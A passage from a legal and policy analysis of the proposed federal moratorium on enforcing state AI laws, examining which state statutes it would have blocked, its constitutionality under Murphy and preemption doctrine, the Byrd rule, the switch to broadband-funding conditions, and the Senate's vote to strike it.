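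Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices, including simulated ones, to a statute that already protected people's names, photographs and likenesses from unauthorized commercial use. Haykel explained that the moratorium's effect on the act could depend on whether a court compared AI with other technology under the amendment alone or under the whole publicity-rights statute. The whole statute treats a cloned voice much like a photograph used without permission, so Tennessee could say that it had only closed a loophole. But the amendment alone looks like a law about AI, because voice cloning was the reason for passing it.

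Cantwell reasoned that digital replica laws were at risk because they "specifically call out AI". That describes Illinois's 2024 law, which lets people sue over unauthorized replicas made with generative AI, better than it describes Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The act protects a person's voice whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation, so a human impressionist could violate it too. The moratorium would more likely have blocked another provision of the act, which lets people sue those who distribute software made mainly to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Tennessee couldn't have defended that provision by saying it concerned only outputs, because it regulates the tool.

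Sexual deepfake laws often impose criminal penalties and let victims sue. Under the moratorium, states could still have prosecuted offenders. Cantwell expected victims to lose their civil claims, but conceded that Washington's law might survive as neutral, presumably because it covers digitally altered images however they are made. The output argument would also have helped the other states, since these suits target the person who shared the image.

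If that argument failed, victims could have lost the state laws they would normally have relied on to seek damages. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request, but Brookings notes that it does not let victims sue.

Virginia's HB 2124 shows how the moratorium could have split a single statute, although it concerns fraud and defamation rather than sexual images specifically. According to VPAP's legislative tracker entry, *Synthetic digital content; definition, penalty, report, effective clause* (2025), the bill made it a separate misdemeanor to use synthetic content in a crime involving fraud. It also extended libel law to such content and let the person depicted sue. Haykel thought the moratorium would spare the criminal part but might void the civil part. However, VPAP (2025) records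 that the main provisions of the identical Senate bill would take effect only if the legislature passed them again in 2026, so Virginia had almost nothing to enforce at the time.

### Older laws on data and algorithms

Many privacy laws that aren't about AI give people rights over automated decisions. By Cantwell's count, 17 states let consumers opt out of profiling, which usually means automated processing of personal data to predict things like someone's health, finances or behavior. The same states require companies to assess the risks of some uses of data. In their letter, the attorneys general gave both kinds of rule as examples of what the moratorium could cover.

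Cantwell's staff expected the privacy laws to lose only their provisions on AI. Haykel was less sure that the rest would survive. He rated the whole Texas Data Privacy and Security Act "possible" and wrote that it would presumably be void if its opt-out regulated AI. Gorecki and colleagues thought the clause was not meant to affect general privacy laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup that one could reasonably read an exception to protect them, but that states couldn't count on courts to agree.

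Cantwell's prediction is the most plausible. A right to see or delete one's data applies to any database and doesn't regulate AI. But an opt-out from profiling limits automated decision systems almost by definition, since a profile is a score or classification that a company uses to decide something. Texas could have answered that its opt-out also covers simple software that follows human-written rules, but most of that software would count as an automated decision system too, because profiling nearly always involves "data analytics". That would have left Texas with few other systems to compare.

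Colorado's privacy law still applies alongside SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it requires companies to honor a request to opt out of profiling when a decision is fully automated or a human only reviews it, but lets them refuse when a human is more involved. The moratorium would have covered profiling in all three cases, because its definition of an automated decision system only required the system to influence the decision.

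Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 had a better chance of surviving. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data, and it lets people sue, though Illinois reduced the damages in 2024. The most similar law that Haykel rated is Maine's LD 1585, which bars public agencies and officials from using facial surveillance, with narrow exceptions. He rated it "possible" because facial recognition overlaps so much with AI, but he noted that a court might see it as a general law on facial recognition of any kind.

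The Illinois law is less directly about AI than Maine's. Its consent duty arises when a company collects the data, whatever the company does with it later. It also applies to a fingerprint scanner at a factory door. A company building a face-search tool could have pointed out that "data-handling" is on the moratorium's list of requirements. But that list appears only in the exceptions, which matter only for laws that regulate AI.

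The moratorium was more likely to have blocked New York's law on addictive feeds than Haykel's "possible" suggests. The Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation For Kids Act of 2024 restricts social media platforms from showing minors algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Haykel said the moratorium did not seem aimed at such laws, though its plain meaning could cover them. A feed that predicts what a child will watch and recommends it fits the moratorium's definition of AI, which includes predictions and recommendations, and New York's law restricts such feeds by name. The law does not restrict other kinds of feed, so New York could not easily have shown that it treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.

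The act's ban on nighttime notifications without consent was not exposed in the same way, because sending a notification doesn't require AI. Similarly, the moratorium could have blocked the limits on algorithmic recommendations in Utah's Minor Protection in Social Media Act, but that act's bans on autoplay and infinite scroll concern ordinary design features. A platform can follow rules like these without changing any algorithm that scores or sorts anything, so Techdirt overstated the moratorium's reach when it concluded that states would be unable to enforce basically any internet regulation.

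The moratorium would more clearly have blocked bans on rent-setting algorithms. Cantwell listed San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis among the cities that had passed them to stop landlords from using shared software to raise rents together. The banned software analyzes market data and recommends a rent, which matches the definition of an automated decision system almost word for word. The cities could not have relied on equal treatment, because their bans single out software. General antitrust law had a much better claim to survive, because it also forbids landlords to fix prices without software, such as by telephone.

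### Rules for the state's own agencies

The two inventories disagree about New Hampshire's HB 1688. The law bars state agencies from using AI to classify people in ways that lead to discrimination, or to identify them in public through real-time biometric surveillance without a warrant. Haykel listed it as one of the two laws she expected the interstate commerce phrase to spare, but Cantwell named it as an example of what the moratorium would block. Cantwell's staff thought states could still govern AI they developed themselves, but not commercial AI they bought.

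Cantwell's distinction follows the interstate commerce wording more closely, and Haykel's rating of the Maine law supports her. He thought Maine's ban on agreements with third parties might count as regulating AI in interstate commerce, and an agency that buys a chatbot makes such an agreement. On this view, the law most at risk of being blocked is Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024, which stops agencies from buying AI systems that don't meet its safeguards.

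Haykel also rated California's SB 896 unlikely to be blocked. The law sets up oversight of generative AI within state government, including a yearly analysis of threats to critical infrastructure. Officials can write that analysis without restricting any AI system, so at least this part of the law would probably have stayed enforceable even if the state bought all its software from vendors.

The word "enforce" would have limited the moratorium's effect on all these laws. A Maryland agency could have kept following the state's purchasing rules by choice, because the moratorium did not require any state to buy AI. The moratorium would have mattered if an agency ignored the rules and someone asked a court to enforce them. Maryland could then also have disputed Congress's power to decide how the state runs its agencies.

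## Could Congress do this, and do it in a budget bill?

Maryland's objection would have been based on the Constitution, and any state could have raised some version of it in court once the moratorium became law. The budget objection came from a Senate rule, so only senators could raise it, and only before the bill passed. The moratorium could have survived one objection and failed on the other.

### A command to the states

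Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. The Supreme Court derived the anti-commandeering doctrine from this limit. Under that doctrine, Congress may not order states to enact, keep or refrain from enacting laws, or make state officials run a federal program.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) traces the anti-commandeering doctrine through three cases, including *New York v. United States* (1992) and *Printz v. United States* (1997). In *New York*, the Court struck down a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In *Printz*, it struck down a requirement that state officers run background checks on handgun buyers.

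The third case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), concerned PASPA, a 1992 statute that barred most states from authorizing sports gambling. New Jersey partly repealed its gambling ban so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. The Court called the distinction between telling states what they must do and telling them what they must not do "empty", and held that Congress could not forbid the repeal.

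The moratorium looks a lot like PASPA because it told states what they could not do and gave companies no federal rule to follow instead. Within days of the text's release, Omer Tene, a partner at Goodwin, said in comments reported by Bracy for the IAPP that he saw a tension with *Murphy*. He added that earlier federal moratoriums had usually covered specific technologies already under federal regulation, such as commercial drones.

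The Just Security commentary *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that PASPA's ban failed in *Murphy* because it gave private people neither rights nor duties, so it could only be an order to the states. It contends that the moratorium had the same defect, and that the national interest in AI could not excuse it because courts do not weigh commandeering against its benefits.

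### The reply from the same case

*Murphy* also explains that a federal law can validly preempt state law only if it rests on one of Congress's listed powers and in substance governs private actors, which it can do by giving them rights. The Court's example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, under which a state "may not enact or enforce a law" related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Like the moratorium, that provision is worded as an order to states. The Court said the wording didn't matter, because the effect was to give airlines a federal right to do business free of such state laws.

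Riggs, then a law student at Yale, applied this reasoning to AI in *Moratoria After Murphy*. He thought that broad preemption without a federal standard was a bad idea but that Congress had the power to impose it. He argued that the moratorium could be understood as giving people a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law.

The practical effects of the two statutes support him. PASPA required states to keep gambling illegal, so a state that obeyed it had to keep restricting its own residents. The moratorium would have lifted restrictions, and a company sued under a state AI law could have used it as a defense, as an airline uses the 1978 Act. The moratorium's use of the verb "enforce" also supports him, because preemption normally takes away a law's legal effect rather than stopping a legislature from passing it.

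Riggs describes the moratorium as a freeze on new laws, so he addresses an objection that does not apply to the House text, which covered old and new laws alike. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then freezes new AI laws, and Montana passes the same ban afterward. Students in Montana could use AI but students in California could not, so it is hard to say what federal right they share. Riggs answers that a right can protect people from a type of law without guaranteeing any particular conduct. Under the House text, neither state could have enforced its ban.

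*Just Security* argues that a federal right must be more than a side effect of forbidding states to act, because otherwise Congress could relabel any command as a right. It accepts, however, that Congress could regulate private action by creating "an explicit right to engage in certain activity". Riggs similarly recommends a sentence making everyone immune from civil liability under the state laws in question. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether judges could infer the right from the House's wording.

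A court could probably have read the moratorium as granting a right, even though its text didn't mention one. The airline clause doesn't mention a right either, but it names the airlines that benefit, and the moratorium named only technologies. A judge would therefore have had to decide who held the right, and the natural answer is anyone a state tried to penalize for making or using AI.

The other requirement, that Congress act under a power listed in the Constitution, would have been easier to meet. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Goodman (2025) saw no obvious federal power to act, because AI need not cross state lines. Her example was a Tennessee company making educational AI for Tennessee schools. But Congress's commerce power reaches local activity too, as Brody noted. *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, an article from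 Vanderbilt's law school, cites *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) on this point. In that case the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, and selling software to a school is more plainly commercial than that.

### Does preemption need a federal policy?

Many critics thought Congress could not remove state rules without supplying its own. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that preemption requires the federal government to "commit to positive policies", and he saw the moratorium as a fallback that might be easier to defend. Goodman said the moratorium was not preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025) also distinguished the two, arguing that a moratorium only pauses state authority and needs no federal standard.

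That is a reasonable way to describe two kinds of policy, but it would not have settled a lawsuit. A company sued in the third year would have had the same defense under a ten-year bar as under a permanent one. A court would still have had to decide whether the bar was valid preemption or a command to the state.

The airline example is a weaker precedent than Riggs suggests. *Just Security* points out that the 1978 clause operated within a comprehensive federal scheme for airlines, and nothing comparable existed for AI. Airlines had a federal regulator, the US Department of Transportation, even if many state officials found it inadequate. The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) describes how 38 state attorneys general complained to Congress in 2022 that the department was not adequately protecting passengers, and asked for authority to enforce consumer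 protection laws against airlines.

*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) notes, however, that when the Act barred state regulation of fares and routes, it also greatly reduced federal regulation of them, because Congress wanted to rely on competition. A federal decision to leave something unregulated can therefore count as federal policy.

Riggs adds that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because too little federal regulation came with it. He also asks what would happen if a valid federal law set drug-labeling rules and included a clause displacing state ones, and Congress later repealed only the federal rules. It would be strange if that repeal turned the remaining clause into an order to the states. Conversely, PASPA's restrictions on private gambling operators did not save its command to the states.

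Riggs also makes a weaker argument. Even when Congress has done nothing, courts strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, and he infers that Congress can do the same by statute. But courts do this one law at a time, after weighing the burden against the local benefit, and the moratorium would have blocked state laws without that weighing.

Riggs suspects that the supposed need for a federal scheme comes from a different doctrine, field preemption. When a statute doesn't say whether it displaces state law, courts infer the answer from how thoroughly Congress has regulated the subject. The moratorium expressly displaced state law, so courts would not have needed to make that inference.

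Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, nevertheless treats the moratorium mainly as field preemption and counts the lack of a federal regulator against it. He also describes a clause that superseded state laws on any "covered entity" and left its AI terms undefined. Both House versions instead barred enforcement by states and defined all three technologies. More usefully, he notes that the Supreme Court has never directly considered a federal law that suspended state authority in a new field without supplementing it. A court would therefore have faced a new question, even if the existing cases favored Congress.

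The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is the closest match in form, and supporters of the moratorium cited it often. For an initial three years, it barred states and localities from taxing internet access and from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. It is a precedent for preempting state law without a federal substitute because, as Frazier and Thierer point out, Congress put no federal tax in place of the state ones. They also note that Congress made the ban permanent in 2016.

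The 1998 Act is shakier as legal authority, because it came twenty years before *Murphy*. Goodman reports that some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate a ban like it, and soon after the decision the Congressional Research Service mentioned a similar argument about federal limits on state taxes. Goodman also lists differences that would make the moratorium harder to defend: online sales are usually interstate, taxes are a well-defined category, and three years is a plausible learning period while ten is "virtually forever in AI time".

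Bullock thought the moratorium was unprecedented because of its breadth. The airline law left states free to license pilots, zone airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage, and he considered a ban on all state regulation of airplanes unthinkable in 1978. Unprecedented breadth is a good reason to vote against a law, but it matters less under *Murphy*. If the bar on commandeering is categorical, as *Just Security* says, a narrow command is as invalid as a broad one, and valid preemption does not become a command by covering more laws. The moratorium would more likely than not have survived when a private company used it as a defense.

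### Rules for a state's own agencies

The case for Congress is much weaker where a state was regulating only itself. Goodman mentions a Texas bill, pending in 2025, that would require agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Such a law would bind only Texas. A company has no general right to have a state government use its product without telling anyone, so it is hard to find a private right for the moratorium to protect. Without one, the moratorium looks like Congress telling a state how to supervise its own staff.

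Congress's best defense would have been that it may regulate states when they do the same things as private businesses. *Murphy* preserved that power for laws that apply evenhandedly, and the Congressional Research Service cites issuing bonds and collecting personal information as examples. Riggs explains that such laws treat a state as an employer or a database owner rather than as a government. But the moratorium was not evenhanded. A state could not have enforced a ban on chatbots against its own agencies, while a bank could still have banned its staff from using them and fired those who did.

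Judges might have avoided the problem by reading the moratorium narrowly. Hung cites *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), in which the Supreme Court required Congress to speak clearly before displacing core areas of state authority. *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) fits even better. It involved the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Frazier and Thierer offer as a model and which forbids state laws that prevent "any entity" from providing telecommunications services. Missouri barred its own cities from providing them, and the Court let the ban stand because "any entity" did not clearly include a state's subdivisions.

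The moratorium's phrase "any law or regulation" is just as broad and no clearer about a state's internal affairs. The moratorium mentioned political subdivisions only to bar them from enforcing AI laws. If a court had followed *Nixon*, states would have kept their agency rules, and the court would not have needed to decide whether Congress could remove them.

### What the Byrd rule asks

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A budget bill passed through reconciliation needs only a simple majority, because debate on it is limited to 20 hours. The Byrd rule limits what the majority can pass this way. Any senator can object that a provision is "extraneous" to the budget, and if the presiding officer agrees, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

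In practice the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, usually makes the decision. She hears both parties' arguments before the bill reaches the floor, and drafters normally remove what she finds extraneous. As R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* notes, the House has no equivalent rule, so the moratorium's passage there did not settle whether it was extraneous.

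The moratorium risked failing two of the Byrd rule's six tests. One excludes any provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue. The other excludes a provision whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to its nonbudgetary parts, wording that Gould (2024), in a Harvard law journal, calls "somewhat cryptic". A change in a tax rate passes easily, but provisions that affect spending or revenue and also make a major policy change are harder to judge.

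Lawmakers can sometimes include policy in a reconciliation bill by making it a condition of spending, according to Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does*. Under the first test, changes in spending count even when they result from new "terms and conditions under which outlays are made" (Gorman 2025, *The Senate's Byrd Rule*). For example, Congress could offer road money only to states that have a seat belt law.

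### The $500 million

This explains why the moratorium shared a section with the $500 million for federal computers, which the Commerce Department was to spend partly on commercial AI. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the placement was deliberate. He expected the committee to argue that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI, making it harder for the government to modernize. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* reports that supporters made a similar argument.

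Frazier and Thierer's second defense is that a single national market might produce economic growth, which would raise tax revenue. They add that the moratorium might save the federal government some minor administrative costs.

Neither defense is convincing. The department could have spent all $500 million with every state AI law in force, and the moratorium would have applied even if the department had spent nothing. States were not receiving the money, so they had no terms to accept or refuse. The growth argument is too broad, since supporters of almost any business deregulation could claim the same effect on tax revenue.

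Weil compared the moratorium with two proposals that the parliamentarian had advised against in 2021. One would have raised the federal minimum wage. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills cost, had found that the increase would substantially affect the budget, including federal wages and benefit programs, but the parliamentarian considered these effects incidental to a broad change in labor policy.

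The other proposal would have given legal status to many undocumented immigrants. PBS News' *Senate parliamentarian deals blow to Democrats' immigration push* reports that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cited an estimate that it would add $140 billion to deficits over ten years. She still advised against it, writing that the policy change "dwarfs its budgetary impact". Weil reasoned that the moratorium was also a major policy change and had a much weaker link to the budget. If a $140 billion effect was incidental, the slightly higher price federal agencies would pay for software surely was too.

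R Street Institute's *The Senate Parliamentarian Doesn't Make the Rules* objected to the immigration decision, arguing that the parliamentarian's advice is neither authoritative nor final and that the Senate itself had never decided the question. Weil's two examples are therefore not binding precedents, but they are good evidence of what MacDonough would have said in 2025, when she was still parliamentarian.

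Senate Republicans could have overridden the parliamentarian with a simple majority. But John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had already refused to do that for border security and taxes, calling it "totally akin to killing the filibuster". Weil thought he was unlikely to do it for AI. The House text would almost certainly have needed 60 votes to stay in the bill.

### The switch to broadband money

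The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, replaced the flat ban with a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet infrastructure. The first Senate version would have denied that funding to states that did not comply with the moratorium. Cruz then revised it so that, by his account, states that kept enforcing AI laws would lose only their share of a new $500 million for the program. That money was separate from the $500 million for Commerce Department computers in the House bill.

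MacDonough found that the Senate version satisfied the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington. This is unsurprising, because the bill now offered states money with conditions attached. MultiState reports that she also asked the committee to clarify the wording, because Democrats argued that it still put the full $42 billion at risk.

The ruling that Inside Global Tech describes covers only the Senate's rewritten moratorium, so it doesn't show that the House text complied with the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech says the Senate rewrote the moratorium because the original was likely to violate that rule. MacDonough probably never had to rule on the House text, because the Senate had already replaced it.

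The condition also changed the constitutional question. *Murphy* matters less when a state can turn down the money, because Congress is not ordering it to comply. But Congress may not attach funding conditions that leave states no real choice, a limit that *Algorithmic Supremacy*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, traces to *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). In that case, Congress had threatened states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid funding if they refused to expand the program.

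Whether the broadband condition was coercive depends largely on how much money was at stake. Split equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a state determined to regulate AI could give up. If the full $42.45 billion was at stake, each state's share would be about $850 million. That is still far less than Medicaid, but if Democrats were right about the wording, Congress would have been adding a new condition to money it had already promised, which was part of the problem in the 2012 Medicaid case. A condition on only the smaller sum was easier to defend in court, but large states such as California could more readily ignore the moratorium.

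No court had to decide, because the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. This vote did not depend on the Byrd rule, since a simple majority can remove a provision by amendment. The moratorium had lost Republican support. *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (Kohler 2025) describes opposition from Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill, had also vowed to oppose the provision. When Blackburn abandoned her compromise with Cruz, she said that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed preemptive federal laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act.
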